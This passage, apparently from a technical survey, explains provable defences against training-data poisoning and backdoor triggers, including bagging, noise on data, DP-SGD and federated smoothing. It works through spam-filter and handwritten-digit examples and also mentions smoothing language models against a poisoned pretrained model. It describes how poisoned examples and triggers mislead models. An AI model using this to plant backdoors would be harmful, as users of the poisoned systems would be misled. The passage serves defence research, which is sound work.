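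Wang and colleagues concluded that certification against backdoors is possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness", and called for new theory and techniques. Weber and colleagues say this work has no evaluation, but it includes an experiment on MNIST. Weber and colleagues' own tests without noise on the test image support the earlier work's conclusion that applying smoothing directly gives weak certificates.

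### Including the test trigger in the Gaussian certificate

RAB's general theorem also lets the defender count the trigger in the test input. The defender draws the test noise at random, independently of the model, and treats the test input as one more noisy input. If the trigger δ has the same length everywhere, its total length across r poisoned training inputs and one test input is √(r + 1) ‖δ‖. For 100 poisoned images and a total radius of 1.23, including the test input lowers the limit on the trigger's length only from 0.1232 to 0.1226.

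In return, the guarantee becomes stronger. It now compares the triggered test input with the same input before the attacker added the trigger. For the mail provider, the watch advertisement with the reference number gets the same class that filters trained on clean texts would have given it without the number. The false labels would still need their own noise. Rose and Oprea add up the training and test changes in this way.

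Two papers extend the joint approach to other kinds of training and data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomness in training with noise on the test input and calculates one certificate for both. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smooths language models by adding noise to the fine-tuning data and the test samples. It assumes that the attacker has already poisoned the pretrained model, whereas RAB's experiments assume that the pretrained network is trustworthy.

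## What is gained by training on noisy random subsets?

RAB and label-flip smoothing train every model on the whole data set, so every poisoned example takes part in every training run. If an attacker changes 130 of the 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s (1%), each by a distance of 1, enough to turn one black pixel white, the combined distance is √130, about 11.4. With σ = 0.5, a defender who adds Gaussian noise to the full set could certify a prediction only if the losing class had less than about 10⁻¹¹⁴ of the vote.

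If each model instead trains on 100 images drawn at random, its training set contains one changed image on average, and more than a third of the training sets contain none.

### Bagging without noise

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a standard way to combine models. The defender draws k training examples at random with replacement, trains a model on them, repeats this N times, and takes a vote over the models' predictions. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this method has a pointwise certificate. The random draw is the smoothing distribution, and the defender adds no noise to inputs or labels.

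Suppose the attacker replaces r examples with anything at all. A subset that misses all r of them is the same before and after the attack, and this happens with probability (1 − r/n)^k. The proof gives up on every other subset: it allows a model that has seen even one poisoned example to vote however the attacker likes. The attack therefore affects a share

m = 1 − (1 − r/n)^k

of the votes. At worst, all of these votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner stays ahead if p_A − p_B > 2m. Solving for r gives the certified radius, which is the largest whole number below

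n(1 − (1 − (p_A − p_B)/2)^(1/k)).

Even if all models agree, m has to stay below one half, which limits r to about 0.69n/k. For the 1s and 7s, the limit is 89 images at k = 100 and 179 at k = 50. It doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so it is the same for the bright four-pixel patch as for a faint smudge. RAB could not certify against that patch in even one image at σ = 0.5 with 1,000 votes.

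Few of the models train on any given example. At k = 100, an example appears in about eight of every 1,000 subsets. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues attribute bagging's effectiveness to this limited influence. They count Levine and Feizi's partition ensembles as a variant of bagging in which exactly one model trains on each example.

Jia and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone. The learner that attains the bound changes its vote whenever its subset contains a poisoned example. With one bad image among 100, an ordinary learner would often still vote the same way, but the certificate doesn't account for this.

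### Inserted and deleted examples

The certificates in the earlier sections cover changes to existing examples. Bagging also covers insertions and deletions, which matters for a spam filter because the watch seller can send new messages. Jia and colleagues give a separate formula for each kind of attack. With n = 13,007, k = 50 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the formulas certify the prediction against 171 modified, 177 inserted or 878 deleted examples.

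Deletion does the least damage because it only makes the clean training set smaller. Modifying an example amounts to deleting it and inserting another, so it does more damage than deletion or insertion alone. In the experiments, the curve for modifications coincided with the curve for an attacker who could mix all three.

### How well plain bagging does

With k = 100 and N = 1,000, Jia and colleagues certified 91.1% of the MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples in a training set of 60,000. Larger subsets gave higher accuracy without an attack, but their certified accuracy fell faster as the number of poisoned examples grew.

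Harder tasks need larger subsets, which limits the certified radius. In the main experiments, the subset size k was 30 for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10. With these sizes, a unanimous vote would certify a prediction against up to 1,300 poisoned images on MNIST (2.2%) but only 65 on CIFAR-10 (0.13%). Using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet allowed k = 100 on CIFAR-10 and raised certified accuracy considerably, but the guarantee then holds only if nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

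These radii already include a stricter failure probability than Cohen and colleagues used. Jia and colleagues divide the allowed 0.001 among all test images and classes, so the chance that even one certificate in the test set is wrong is at most 0.1%. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, 1,000 unanimous votes then establish a vote share of at least 0.982 instead of 0.993.

On the 1s and 7s, bagging with k = 50 certified 96.95% of the test images against 50 poisoned examples. Jia and colleagues report zero for the method of Wang and colleagues, which flips pixels and labels at random. That result was certain in advance because replacing an image can change 784 pixels and a label. Wang and colleagues' method would need a radius of 785 changed values to cover one image, but with 1,000 votes and the flip probability of 0.3 that Jia and colleagues chose, it can certify fewer than ten changed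 values. The comparison is fair for an attacker who replaces whole images, but it doesn't show which method is better when the attacker changes a few pixels.

### Flipping values inside the subsets

Bagging does not take advantage of any limit on how much an attacker can change each example. If the attacker can alter only one word in a message, randomly changing words might hide the alteration, so a subset that contains the message need not be treated as corrupted.

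*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines the two ideas. The defender draws a random subset, then randomly changes some of the input values and labels in it. To protect against backdoors, the defender also randomizes the test input in the same way. Each input value must come from a fixed set, such as black or white for a pixel, or present or absent for a word.

Suppose a mail provider has 13,007 messages and uses k = 100. The watch seller changes one word and the label in each of 130 messages. Bagging alone certifies nothing, because m is 0.63. If the provider also flips every word entry and label with probability q = 0.2, a subset with one poisoned message differs from its clean version in only two noisy values. The best test for telling the two versions apart has a hit rate at most 0.6 above its false-alarm rate. Averaged over all subsets, this gap is 0.44, so a vote share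 above 0.94 is enough for a certificate.

The gain disappears if the seller rewrites the messages. With 50 words changed in each, the noise hides almost nothing, and the bound returns to 0.63. The noise also corrupts the training data by reversing a fifth of the word entries that the filter learns from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images and on malware detection. They report that it matched or beat the best earlier methods when the attacker did not change the test input, and beat them on backdoor attacks.

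According to Rose and Oprea, BagFlip treats the label as one more input value, so the number of classes must equal the number of possible input values, and labels and inputs must have the same noise. It can therefore certify against false labels for black-and-white images with two classes, but not for black-and-white images of the ten digits.

BagFlip also counts changed values without regard to their size. An attacker allowed a perturbation of length 0.1 can spread it over every pixel of an image, and BagFlip then certifies no more than bagging does.

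### Grouping the subsets

Rose and Oprea's framework can include a limit on the size of each change the attacker makes. The defender draws a random subset of the training data, adds Gaussian, Laplace, uniform or flip noise to the inputs, and may flip labels with a separate probability. If the attacker can alter the test input, the defender adds noise to that too.

For n = 13,007 and k = 100 there are about 10⁴¹¹ possible draws. Rose and Oprea avoid enumerating them by pairing each clean subset with the poisoned subset from the same draw. The f-divergence between the clean and poisoned mixtures is at most the average f-divergence over these pairs.

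Nearly all of the pairs are alike. What matters is the number s of poisoned examples in the subset, because the noise has the same distribution for every example. Draws with the same s go into one group, and s follows a binomial distribution with k trials and probability r/n. The average over 10⁴¹¹ pairs becomes a sum of k + 1 terms:

τ = P(0) δ(0) + P(1) δ(1) + … + P(k) δ(k).

P(s) is the probability of drawing s poisoned examples, and δ(s) is the largest divergence that s poisoned examples can cause. With Gaussian noise and a limit of ε on each change, the s changes have a combined length of at most ε√s. The total variation distance, which is the hockey-stick divergence of order 1, is then

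δ(s) = 2Φ(ε√s/(2σ)) − 1.

For a backdoor, ε√s becomes √(sε² + ε_te²), where ε_te is the limit on the change to the test input.

Pairing the subsets is equivalent to telling the hypothetical statistician which examples the defender drew. She cannot do worse with this information, so the bound remains valid. In plain bagging, the information doesn't help her if all the examples are different, because she can already see which ones are in the subset. Rose and Oprea therefore recover Jia and colleagues' certificate exactly for an attacker who replaces examples.

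With noise, the information may help her, but the real learner doesn't have it, so the true robustness may be greater than the bound. BagFlip's proof also assumes she has this information. The two methods give identical certificates in every setting that BagFlip covers, though Rose and Oprea's formulas are faster to evaluate when the attacker changes only a few of many pixels.

### One percent poison, with and without noise

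In the earlier example, 130 of the 13,007 images were changed. Let k = 100, ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, and assume the labels and the test input are untouched.

| Poisoned images in the subset | Share of subsets | Distance, bagging alone | Distance, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.0% | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 1 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | 1.8% | 1 | at least 0.95 |
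| All subsets | 100% | 0.63 | 0.48 |

Without noise, the attack can move up to 63% of the votes, so even a class that wins every vote could lose its majority. With noise, the attack can move at most 48%, so a class with more than 98.2% of the votes keeps its majority. Most of the improvement comes from subsets with one poisoned image, where the noise hides part of the change.

The hockey-stick bound gives a better certificate than the total variation distance alone. At β = 2.5 it certifies any vote share above about 0.962, which doubles the share that the losing class may have. A vote of 9,750 to 250 among 10,000 models would establish such a share, even with the failure probability divided among all 2,163 test images.

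If ε rises to 2, the length of the bright four-pixel patch, the total variation distance returns to 0.62. A change of this size is four times the standard deviation of the noise, so the statistician can nearly always detect it. False labels have the same effect unless the defender also adds noise to the labels.

### Which noise works best

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. They also used two-class versions of both data sets, with only the 1s and 7s from MNIST and only the airplanes and birds from CIFAR-10. They started every network from random weights, so their certificates, unlike RAB's original ones, don't depend on a trusted pretrained network.

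One experiment compared Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise on MNIST, with k = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel for each. The attacker faced a limit on the Euclidean length of each change, on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, or on the largest change to any pixel. Gaussian noise did best in most cases. Laplace noise did slightly better when the limit was on the sum and the attacker had poisoned at least 1.5% of the data. Bagging without noise had the highest accuracy when no data was poisoned, because noise makes the images harder to learn from.

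Uniform noise was competitive only for limits on the sum and for less than about 1.2% poison. The 1.2% figure follows from the grouping formula. With uniform noise, the hockey-stick divergence is the same at every order from 1 upwards, so the total variation distance must stay below one half. For a change of 1 to a single pixel, the distance reaches one half at 1.196% poison, and no number of votes can certify more. Gaussian noise has no such maximum because the divergence keeps shrinking at higher orders, although the required vote share rises.

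The benefit of limiting ε faded quickly as ε grew. On MNIST, the certified radius was much larger than bagging's at ε = 1, but at ε = 2 the two were nearly equal, as in the worked example. Adding noise to the subsets therefore helps against faint changes but adds little to the protection plain bagging gives against visible ones.

### Backdoors, compared with RAB

In their backdoor experiments, Rose and Oprea let the attacker perturb both the training images and the test image, with a perturbation norm of up to 1 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They ran RAB on the full training set with the same noise levels. On the MNIST 1s and 7s, training on noisy subsets of 100 images kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training set (260 images) poisoned, while RAB's certified accuracy was trivial beyond 0.5%.

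RAB reaches its limit much earlier. At σ = 1, the higher of the two noise levels, it could certify robustness against at most seven poisoned images, or 0.05%, even if all 10,000 votes agreed. To reach 0.5%, σ would have to be about 2.7, almost three times the range from black to white. In a random subset, the noise needs to hide only about kr/n poisoned images, two in this case, instead of all 260.

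A certified accuracy of 45% is below the roughly 50% that always answering "1" would give, but the result shows that training on noisy subsets can certify far more poisoned images than RAB.

This experiment also depended on the higher-order divergences. At 2% poison and σ = 1, the total variation bound is 0.59, which is too large to certify any prediction. At β = 4, the bound certifies a prediction if the losing class has less than about 4.6% of the vote.

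### Noise on the labels

When the attacker could change labels as well as inputs, Rose and Oprea used label noise that left each label correct with probability 0.9. This noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. On the 1s and 7s with k = 30, strong noise on both images and labels gave some certificates against up to 3.5% poison, while plain bagging can never certify more than 2.3% at that k.

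Their explanation is that a model can still recognize an image when each of its hundreds of pixels is noisy, but the image has only one label, and a model trained on a wrong label learns something false.

Label noise also hides a false label less well when there are more classes, so the noise harms ten-class tasks while protecting them less.

### Smaller subsets or more noise

A defender who wants a larger radius can add noise or draw fewer examples. For the 130 changed images with ε = 1, the required vote shares are:

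| Subset size k | Noise | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | impossible |
| 100 | σ = 0.5 | above 96.2% |
| 50 | none | above 89.5% |
| 50 | σ = 0.5 | above 78.5% |

Halving the subset helps more here than adding noise, and plain bagging with 50 images also covers false labels and changes of any size. The choice depends on whether halving the subset or adding noise loses the models more votes, which has to be measured in experiments. A network may learn more about 1s and 7s from 50 clean images than from 100 noisy ones, but on a harder task 50 images could be too few.

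Rose and Oprea's comparisons don't settle this, because they gave plain bagging the same k as the noisy subsets. Bagging could reach 3.5% poison on the 1s and 7s with subsets of 19 images or fewer, but they don't report how accurate such models would be. They say they don't understand the trade-off between subsampling and noise very well. They advise against noise when ε is large, because noise strong enough to hide the changes would make the images unrecognizable.

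They also list having to train thousands of models as a limitation. Training them in parallel takes less time, and they suggest looking for closed-form solutions like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues found for linear regression.

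## Can the noise go into the training algorithm instead of the data?

A defender can leave the training data unchanged and randomize the training itself. A model learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. For each training example, the learner computes a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way. A poisoned example influences the model only through its gradient, so the defender can limit that influence by capping the length of every gradient and adding noise to mask what remains.

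DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, does both. Researchers developed it to stop trained models from revealing individual training examples. Each step of training has four parts:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient, and shorten any gradient longer than the clipping norm C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
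4. Move the parameters a small distance against the noisy sum.

The mail provider trains N filters this way on the same messages, with fresh noise each time, and takes a vote. No message the watch seller writes can change the sum by more than C in any step.

### From privacy to poisoning

Differential privacy limits how much a single training example can change the distribution of trained models. Take two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and let E be any set of possible models. For some β of at least 1 and some H, the definition requires

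P(model trained on S is in E) ≤ β P(model trained on S′ is in E) + H.

For a given β, the smallest H that works for every such pair is the worst-case hockey-stick divergence of order β. The privacy literature writes H as δ and β as e^ε, where ε is unrelated to the limit on the change to one example.

If E is the set of models that misclassify the watch advertisement, the inequality limits how many votes one changed message can move. For r changed messages, the provider applies the inequality r times, changing one message at a time, an argument called group privacy. With H = 0, the losing class's share grows from 1 − p to at most β^r (1 − p). At β = 1.1, 1,000 unanimous votes would certify a prediction against 44 changed messages. When H is above zero, the bound on the losing share increases by H(1 + β + … + β^(r−1)).

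*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the same reasoning to give a guarantee about an average. The attacker tries to lower a cost, such as the distance between the trained model and the model the attacker wants, averaged over the training noise. If the cost is never negative and H = 0, changing r examples can reduce the average cost to no less than 1/β^r of its original value. At β = 1.1, halving it takes at least eight changed examples. The attacker may add, delete or rewrite examples, and knows everything except the noise draws.

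This guarantee needs only one trained model and no vote, but it doesn't ensure that any particular prediction stays the same. It is also weaker when H is above zero, as it always is with Gaussian noise, because the bound then doesn't rule out complete success for the attacker after a finite number of changes. Ma and colleagues attacked two kinds of private learner and succeeded once they could poison enough examples. Their attacks did less damage than the bound allows, so either the bound is loose or better attacks exist.

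### One hundred noisy steps

For Gaussian noise, a direct calculation gives a better certificate than applying the inequality r times. Suppose the provider trains for 100 steps and uses all the messages in each one. Replacing one message removes a gradient of length at most C and adds another, so the sum of the gradients changes by at most 2C.

The hypothetical statistician now watches the noisy sum at every step and has to decide whether the data are clean or poisoned. She knows the current model, so she knows which two sums to compare, and they are never more than 2C apart. Her 100 measurements have independent noise, so the distances combine like lengths along perpendicular directions:

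√(100 × (2C)²) = 20C.

The noise has standard deviation σC, so the whole training run gives her the same evidence as a single Gaussian measurement shifted by 20/σ standard deviations. The prediction depends only on the final model, which tells her less than the full record of noisy sums. With two classes, the prediction is therefore safe if

20/σ < Φ⁻¹(p).

With 1,000 unanimous votes, p is at least 0.9931 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.46, so σ must exceed about 8.1. To certify robustness to a single replaced message, the provider has to add noise to every parameter at every step, with a standard deviation more than about 8.1 times the clipping norm.

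Protecting against ten replaced messages takes ten times as much noise as protecting against one, because all ten gradients may point the same way. In RAB, the required noise grows only with the square root of the number of replaced messages. Longer training also requires more noise. Training for 1,000 steps would raise the noise required for one replaced message from 8.1 to about 26.

This does more harm to larger models. With 13,007 messages, the sum of the gradients has a length of at most 13,007C. A linear filter with 1,000 parameters would receive noise with a length of about 260C, or 2% of that maximum. A neural network with 11 million parameters would receive noise with a length of about 27,000C, or about twice the maximum.

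### Random batches

If a batch includes each message with probability γ, a poisoned message is absent from most steps, and the statistician can't tell in advance which ones. According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues, with enough noise, a step with random batches gives her about as little information as a full-batch step with noise σ/γ.

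In the 100-step example, σ = 3 certifies nothing with full batches. If each batch contains about a tenth of the messages, the effective noise is 30 clipping norms, and the same unanimous vote certifies three replaced messages.

This protection still degrades the model, because the sum of the gradients over a tenth of the messages is also about a tenth as long. Noise of 3 on such a batch is as strong relative to the gradients as noise of 30 on the full set. The provider does save computation, since each step needs only a tenth as many gradients.

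The approximation fails when σ is small. The noise then no longer hides a poisoned gradient in the batch, so the proof can rely only on training runs that never draw it. Bagging relies on such runs too, but it draws its subset only once, while a learner that goes through the data eight times in small batches misses a given example in only about 0.03% of runs.

### A mistake about groups

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used differential privacy with random batches to derive pointwise certificates. They claimed guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones.

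Saxena and colleagues found an error in the theorem for groups. The theorem assumes that the sum of gradients moves by at most one clipping norm when up to r examples differ, but it can move by as much as r clipping norms. The claimed improvement therefore needs to be rechecked with a correct bound.

The corrected version treats the batch as containing poison with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^r and divides the noise level by r. This is valid but very conservative, because it assumes that any batch with one poisoned example contains all r. Suppose an attacker adds 50 images to CIFAR-10 and the learner uses batches of about 128. Then 88% of the batches contain no poisoned images, 11% contain one, and only 0.7% contain more. At such settings the original mistake affects few batches, but it still invalidates the proof.

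### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues avoid both problems by counting how many poisoned examples each batch contains. Their attacker may add or remove up to R examples in total, so a replacement counts as two changes. For every split into additions and removals, they know which pair of distributions is easiest to tell apart. Each distribution in the pair is a mixture of Gaussians, weighted by the binomial probability of drawing 0, 1, 2 or more of the affected examples.

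The analysis combines thousands of training steps using the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The losses from separate steps add up, so a computer can find the distribution of their total by repeated convolution. That distribution determines the privacy profile, which is the value of H for every β, and the profile gives the worst-case vote share. The calculation uses a Google software library that rounds in the safe direction.

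They check each of the R + 1 splits separately, because additions and removals leave different evidence. Adding examples may produce a gradient that could only come from the poisoned set, while removing examples may produce one that could only come from the clean set. Taking the largest H over all splits first certifies less, because it allows for a combination of evidence that no single attack produces.

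For additions and removals, Saxena and colleagues prove that their bound is tight if the defender uses only the vote shares and the training settings. In the worst case, the poisoned gradients all have the full clipping norm and point the same way at every step. Gradients from real examples are unlikely to do this throughout training, so the true radius may be much larger.

### How many examples this covers

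The experiments used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet data that the certificates don't cover. The main settings were:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Average batch | 128 | 128 |
| Chance that a batch includes a given image | 0.256% | 0.213% |
| Noise σ, in clipping norms | 3 | 3 |
| Passes through the data | 8 | 8 |
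| Steps | 3,125 | 3,750 |
| Effective noise σ/γ | 1,172 | 1,406 |

We can estimate the largest possible radius from these settings. On CIFAR-10, one added image shifts the statistician's evidence by about √3,125/1,172, or 0.048 standard deviations. If 1,000 models agreed, the defender could certify roughly 50 additions or removals, or about 25 replaced images (0.05% of the training set). With 15 passes through the data instead of 8, the limit would fall below 40 additions or removals. The limits for MNIST are slightly higher.

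Each replaced image can have any content and any label, because DP-SGD clips the gradient of a mislabelled example like any other. This is the main advantage over RAB, which covers only small changes to the images and no changes to the labels.

Bagging also covers arbitrary changes, and it can certify predictions against many more of them. If 1,000 models, each trained on a subset of 100 images using features from a pretrained network, voted unanimously, they would certify a CIFAR-10 prediction against up to 327 replaced images, even with the failure probability divided among all test images. Saxena and colleagues compared DP-SGD with Levine and Feizi's partition ensembles but not with bagging. A partition ensemble with 100 parts can certify a prediction against at most 49 additions or removals, about the same as the DP-SGD limit. Their plots do show that the privacy profile certifies more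 than earlier accounting methods for DP-SGD.

The noise also makes the models less accurate. The summed gradients of a batch of 128 have a length of at most 128 clipping norms, while the noise on 11 million parameters has a length of about 10,000. Training still works because the noise is spread over millions of directions and partly cancels over thousands of steps, but the models learn less from the data.

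To recover some of the accuracy, Saxena and colleagues used 50 altered copies of each image, a method from earlier work on private training. They also froze the network's batch normalization layers, which normally rescale each image's features using the other images in the batch. If these layers stayed active, a poisoned image could change the gradients of clean ones, and clipping each gradient would no longer limit the poisoned image's influence.

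### Adding noise to the test image

The same accounting can also cover a backdoor trigger in the test image. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image and includes the privacy loss from this extra step in the total.

In the Gaussian approximation, the squared shifts add. Suppose the test noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the trigger has a length of 0.2. The trigger then contributes a shift of 1, which leaves √(2.46² − 1²), or about 2.25, for the training data. The defender can therefore certify only about 9% fewer training examples.

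Saxena and colleagues also combine test noise with partition ensembles. If an attacker changes 10 of 100 parts and adds a trigger as long as one standard deviation of the test noise, a winning class that had 95% of the vote keeps at least 65%.

A third combination adds noise to the training images before DP-SGD, to defend against an attacker who can change each image only by a limited distance. The proof multiplies H by the total variation distance between the noisy clean images and the noisy changed ones. If the attacker changes one image by one standard deviation of the noise, this factor is 0.38. With ten such changes, the combined change is √10 standard deviations and the factor is 0.89, so most of the benefit is lost. The theorem gives a single length for the changes to all the images, and the proof holds only if this is their combined length. If the experiments used the length of one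 image's change, they overstate the radius.

### Noise on a shared model

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own examples, and the server averages their updates. A malicious client can poison its local data and enlarge its update before sending it.

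*CRFL*, by Xie, Chen and colleagues, adds the noise to the model's parameters. After each round except the last, the server shrinks the parameter vector to length ρ if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise. After the last round, it only shrinks the vector. It then makes 1,000 noisy copies of the finished model and takes a vote among their predictions, so all the votes come from a single trained model.

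The certificate covers backdoor patterns up to a certain size, which depends on the number of malicious clients, the share of their examples that are poisoned and how much they enlarge their updates. Doubling the number of equally strong attackers halves the certified radius. The certificate holds only if all of them attack in the same single round. The proof requires a convex loss, so the experiments used logistic regression on handwritten characters and loan records.

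In theory, each later round of clean training multiplies the bound on the KL divergence between the clean and poisoned models by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1, because the new noise masks part of their remaining difference. If σ equals ρ, ten clean rounds reduce the bound to about 2% of its initial value, but the noise on each parameter is then as large as the norm allowed for the whole model. If σ is a fifth of ρ, even 1,000 rounds reduce the bound by less than 0.1%. In the experiments, more rounds didn't increase the largest certified radius. *CRFL* attributes this to numerical error, but exact arithmetic would also give almost no gain at such noise levels.

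The vote doesn't quite match the proof either. The proof gets the reduction over the later rounds by averaging over the training noise, but all 1,000 copies come from one training run and so share the same training noise. To estimate the average in the proof, the server would have to repeat the training for each vote.

*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested this defence against a new backdoor attack. When the noise was strong enough for the certified radius to cover the trigger, the defence stopped the attack, but accuracy fell sharply.

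CRFL argues that its method needs less noise than federated learning with differential privacy, which has to hide everything about a client. Xie, Long and colleagues returned to the privacy approach in 2023 and studied what it guarantees against poisoning in federated learning. Rose and Oprea describe the property studied in the 2023 paper as similar to the average guarantee of Ma and colleagues.

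## Which changes to the training data do the certificates cover?

The watch seller can mislabel spam, rewrite training messages, send new ones, or put a reference number in the advertisement itself. Each certificate covers some of these changes and holds the rest fixed:

| Scheme | Labels | Training inputs | Examples affected | Insertions and deletions | Test input | Unit of the radius | Also fixed |
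|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flip smoothing, Rosenfeld and colleagues | Any change | No change | Up to r | No | No change | Flipped labels | Features of all inputs |
| Discrete noise on everything, Wang and colleagues | Any change | Any change | Any number, within the total | No | Any change, within the total | Changed pixels plus changed labels | Size of the training set |
| RAB, Weber and colleagues | No change | Small changes | Any number, within the total | No | No change | Combined length of all changes | Pretrained network |
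| Bagging, Jia and colleagues | Any change | Any change | Up to r | Yes | No change | Examples | Pretrained network, if used |
| BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues | Only with as many classes as input values | A few values each | Up to r | No | A few values | Examples | Size of the training set |
| Noisy subsets, Rose and Oprea | Any change | Up to ε each | Up to r | No | Limited distance | Examples, for a given ε | Size of the training set |
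| DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues | Any change | Any change | Up to r | Yes | Limited distance, with test noise | Examples added or removed | Pretrained network |

"No change" to the test input means that the certificate compares two predictions for the same message, which may contain a trigger. All the schemes also assume that the attacker can't alter the training code or its settings.

### Five attacks on the 1s and 7s

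Suppose the defender trains on the 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s. In four of the attacks below, the attacker changes or adds 100 training images. The bright patch is the four-pixel square of length 2, which also appears in the test image. The faint change moves each image by a distance of 0.1. In the fifth attack, the attacker poisons the pretrained network that supplies the features.

| Scheme | Bright patch, false labels | Faint change, correct labels | False labels only | Added images | Poisoned pretrained network |
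|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-flip smoothing | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Discrete noise on everything | Radius too small | Radius too small | Radius too small | No | No |
| RAB | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bagging | Training data only | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| BagFlip | Only near unanimity | Yes | Yes | Through bagging | No |
| Noisy subsets | Only near unanimity | Yes | Yes | Through bagging | No |
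| DP-SGD | Too many images | Too many images | Too many images | Too many images | No |

"Yes" means that a realistic number of votes could certify a prediction, not that every prediction would pass.

The faint change shows how much a scheme gains from a limit on the size of each change. With σ = 0.5, RAB needs a vote share above 97.7%, because 100 changes of 0.1 have a combined length of 1. Bagging with subsets of 50 images needs 82%, the same as if the attacker had replaced the images entirely. If the defender adds noise with σ = 0.5 to those subsets, the required share falls to about 53% under Rose and Oprea's formula. The noise may also lower the vote share the scheme achieves, so the comparison doesn't show which scheme would certify more images.

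For false labels, bagging again needs 82%. At this subset size, it can't certify a prediction against more than 179 changed examples, however many models vote, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues certified some predictions against 2,000 flips. RAB covers no flips because it adds no noise to the labels.

Wang and colleagues count false labels as changes, but their certified radius of two covers at most two of them, fewer than the 504 changes made by the attack with the bright patch.

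A DP-SGD certificate covers any kind of change to a training example, but only for a few examples. With the noise, average batch size and eight passes that Saxena and colleagues used, a certificate based on 1,000 unanimous votes on this data set would cover about 26 added or removed images, or 13 replaced ones.

### Added examples

RAB and label-flip smoothing can't certify a prediction against even one insertion, because their noise leaves the number of training images unchanged. A noisy copy of 13,007 images can never equal a noisy copy of 13,107, and counting the images is enough to tell them apart. Bagging avoids this problem because every model trains on k images, whatever the size of the full set. DP-SGD avoids it by drawing batches of random size.

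Rose and Oprea exclude insertions and deletions from their threat model, but a defender can still use their models to certify against both. Each model trains on a random subset, and the added noise can count as part of the learner's randomness, so the bagging formulas for insertions and deletions apply to the same votes. These formulas don't use the noise to strengthen the certificate, but that loses nothing here because an inserted image need not resemble any clean one.

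The right formula depends on which data set the defender holds. A defender who has clean data and wants to know what an attacker could do by adding 100 images later needs the insertion formula, which requires a vote share above about 73% when k = 50. If the attacker has already added the images, the clean set is the defender's set with 100 images deleted, so the deletion formula applies and about 66% is enough.

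Partition ensembles also cover insertions if a message's content alone determines which part it goes into, because an added message then affects only one part. Rose and Oprea point out that replacing a message may affect two parts, because the new content can belong in a different part from the old.

### A bright patch in the test image

The bagging certificate covers the patched and mislabelled training images together. If the winning class has more than 82% of the vote, models trained on the clean set would give the patched test image the same class, but they might give the unpatched image a different one.

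To cover the patch in the test image too, the defender has to hide it with noise, which is difficult even if the training data are clean. In that case, a patch of length 2 requires σ above 0.81 when 1,000 models agree. With 100 poisoned training images, subsets of 50 and σ = 1, Rose and Oprea's method requires the losing class to have less than about 0.29% of the vote. A unanimous vote of about 2,400 models could establish that, but the models would have to classify images with noise whose standard deviation equals the difference between black and white.

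BagFlip can cover the same attack on black-and-white images. If each value is flipped with probability 0.2, the losing labels' share of the vote must be below about 0.07%, which takes nearly 10,000 unanimous votes to establish.

Rose and Oprea tested false labels and changes to the test image only in separate experiments. A typical backdoor attack, which combines the two, fits their framework, but their experiments didn't test it.

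### A poisoned feature extractor

An attacker could build a pretrained network that maps every image containing a certain trigger to the features of a typical 7. The defender's models would all classify a 1 with the trigger as a 7, even if every training example were clean. Their agreement would produce a large certified radius for the wrong class.

More votes or more noise on the defender's own training set wouldn't help, because the problem is outside that set. Training from random weights, as Rose and Oprea did, avoids it. A defender who needs pretraining could make it part of the base learner and smooth the pretraining data too, but would then have to pretrain a network for each vote.

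Learning features from the training images without using their labels requires no outside data. But if the attacker can alter those images, one altered image may change the features of all the others.

### What RAB compares

RAB's attacker may add patterns to training inputs and also change their labels, but the certificate that Weber and colleagues derive undoes only the patterns. It compares these two cases:

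- The training set has the patterns and the false labels, and the test input has the trigger.
- The training set has the false labels but no patterns, and the test input has the trigger.

Suppose the watch seller gets 100 watch advertisements into the training set, labels them legitimate, and adds the reference number to each. The filter may learn that the number indicates legitimate mail, but it may also learn that watch advertisements are legitimate. If the false labels alone are enough to let the new advertisement through, removing the reference numbers doesn't change the filter's answer. RAB can then certify the answer "legitimate" with a large radius, although a filter trained on correct labels would have blocked the message.

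The certificate also doesn't compare the advertisement with and without its number. If genuine order confirmations contain similar numbers, even a filter trained on clean data might let the advertisement through with the number and block it without. The seller could then get past the filter without poisoning anything, and RAB's guarantee would still hold. By contrast, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* defines backdoor robustness as keeping the same prediction when both the training set and the test input change.

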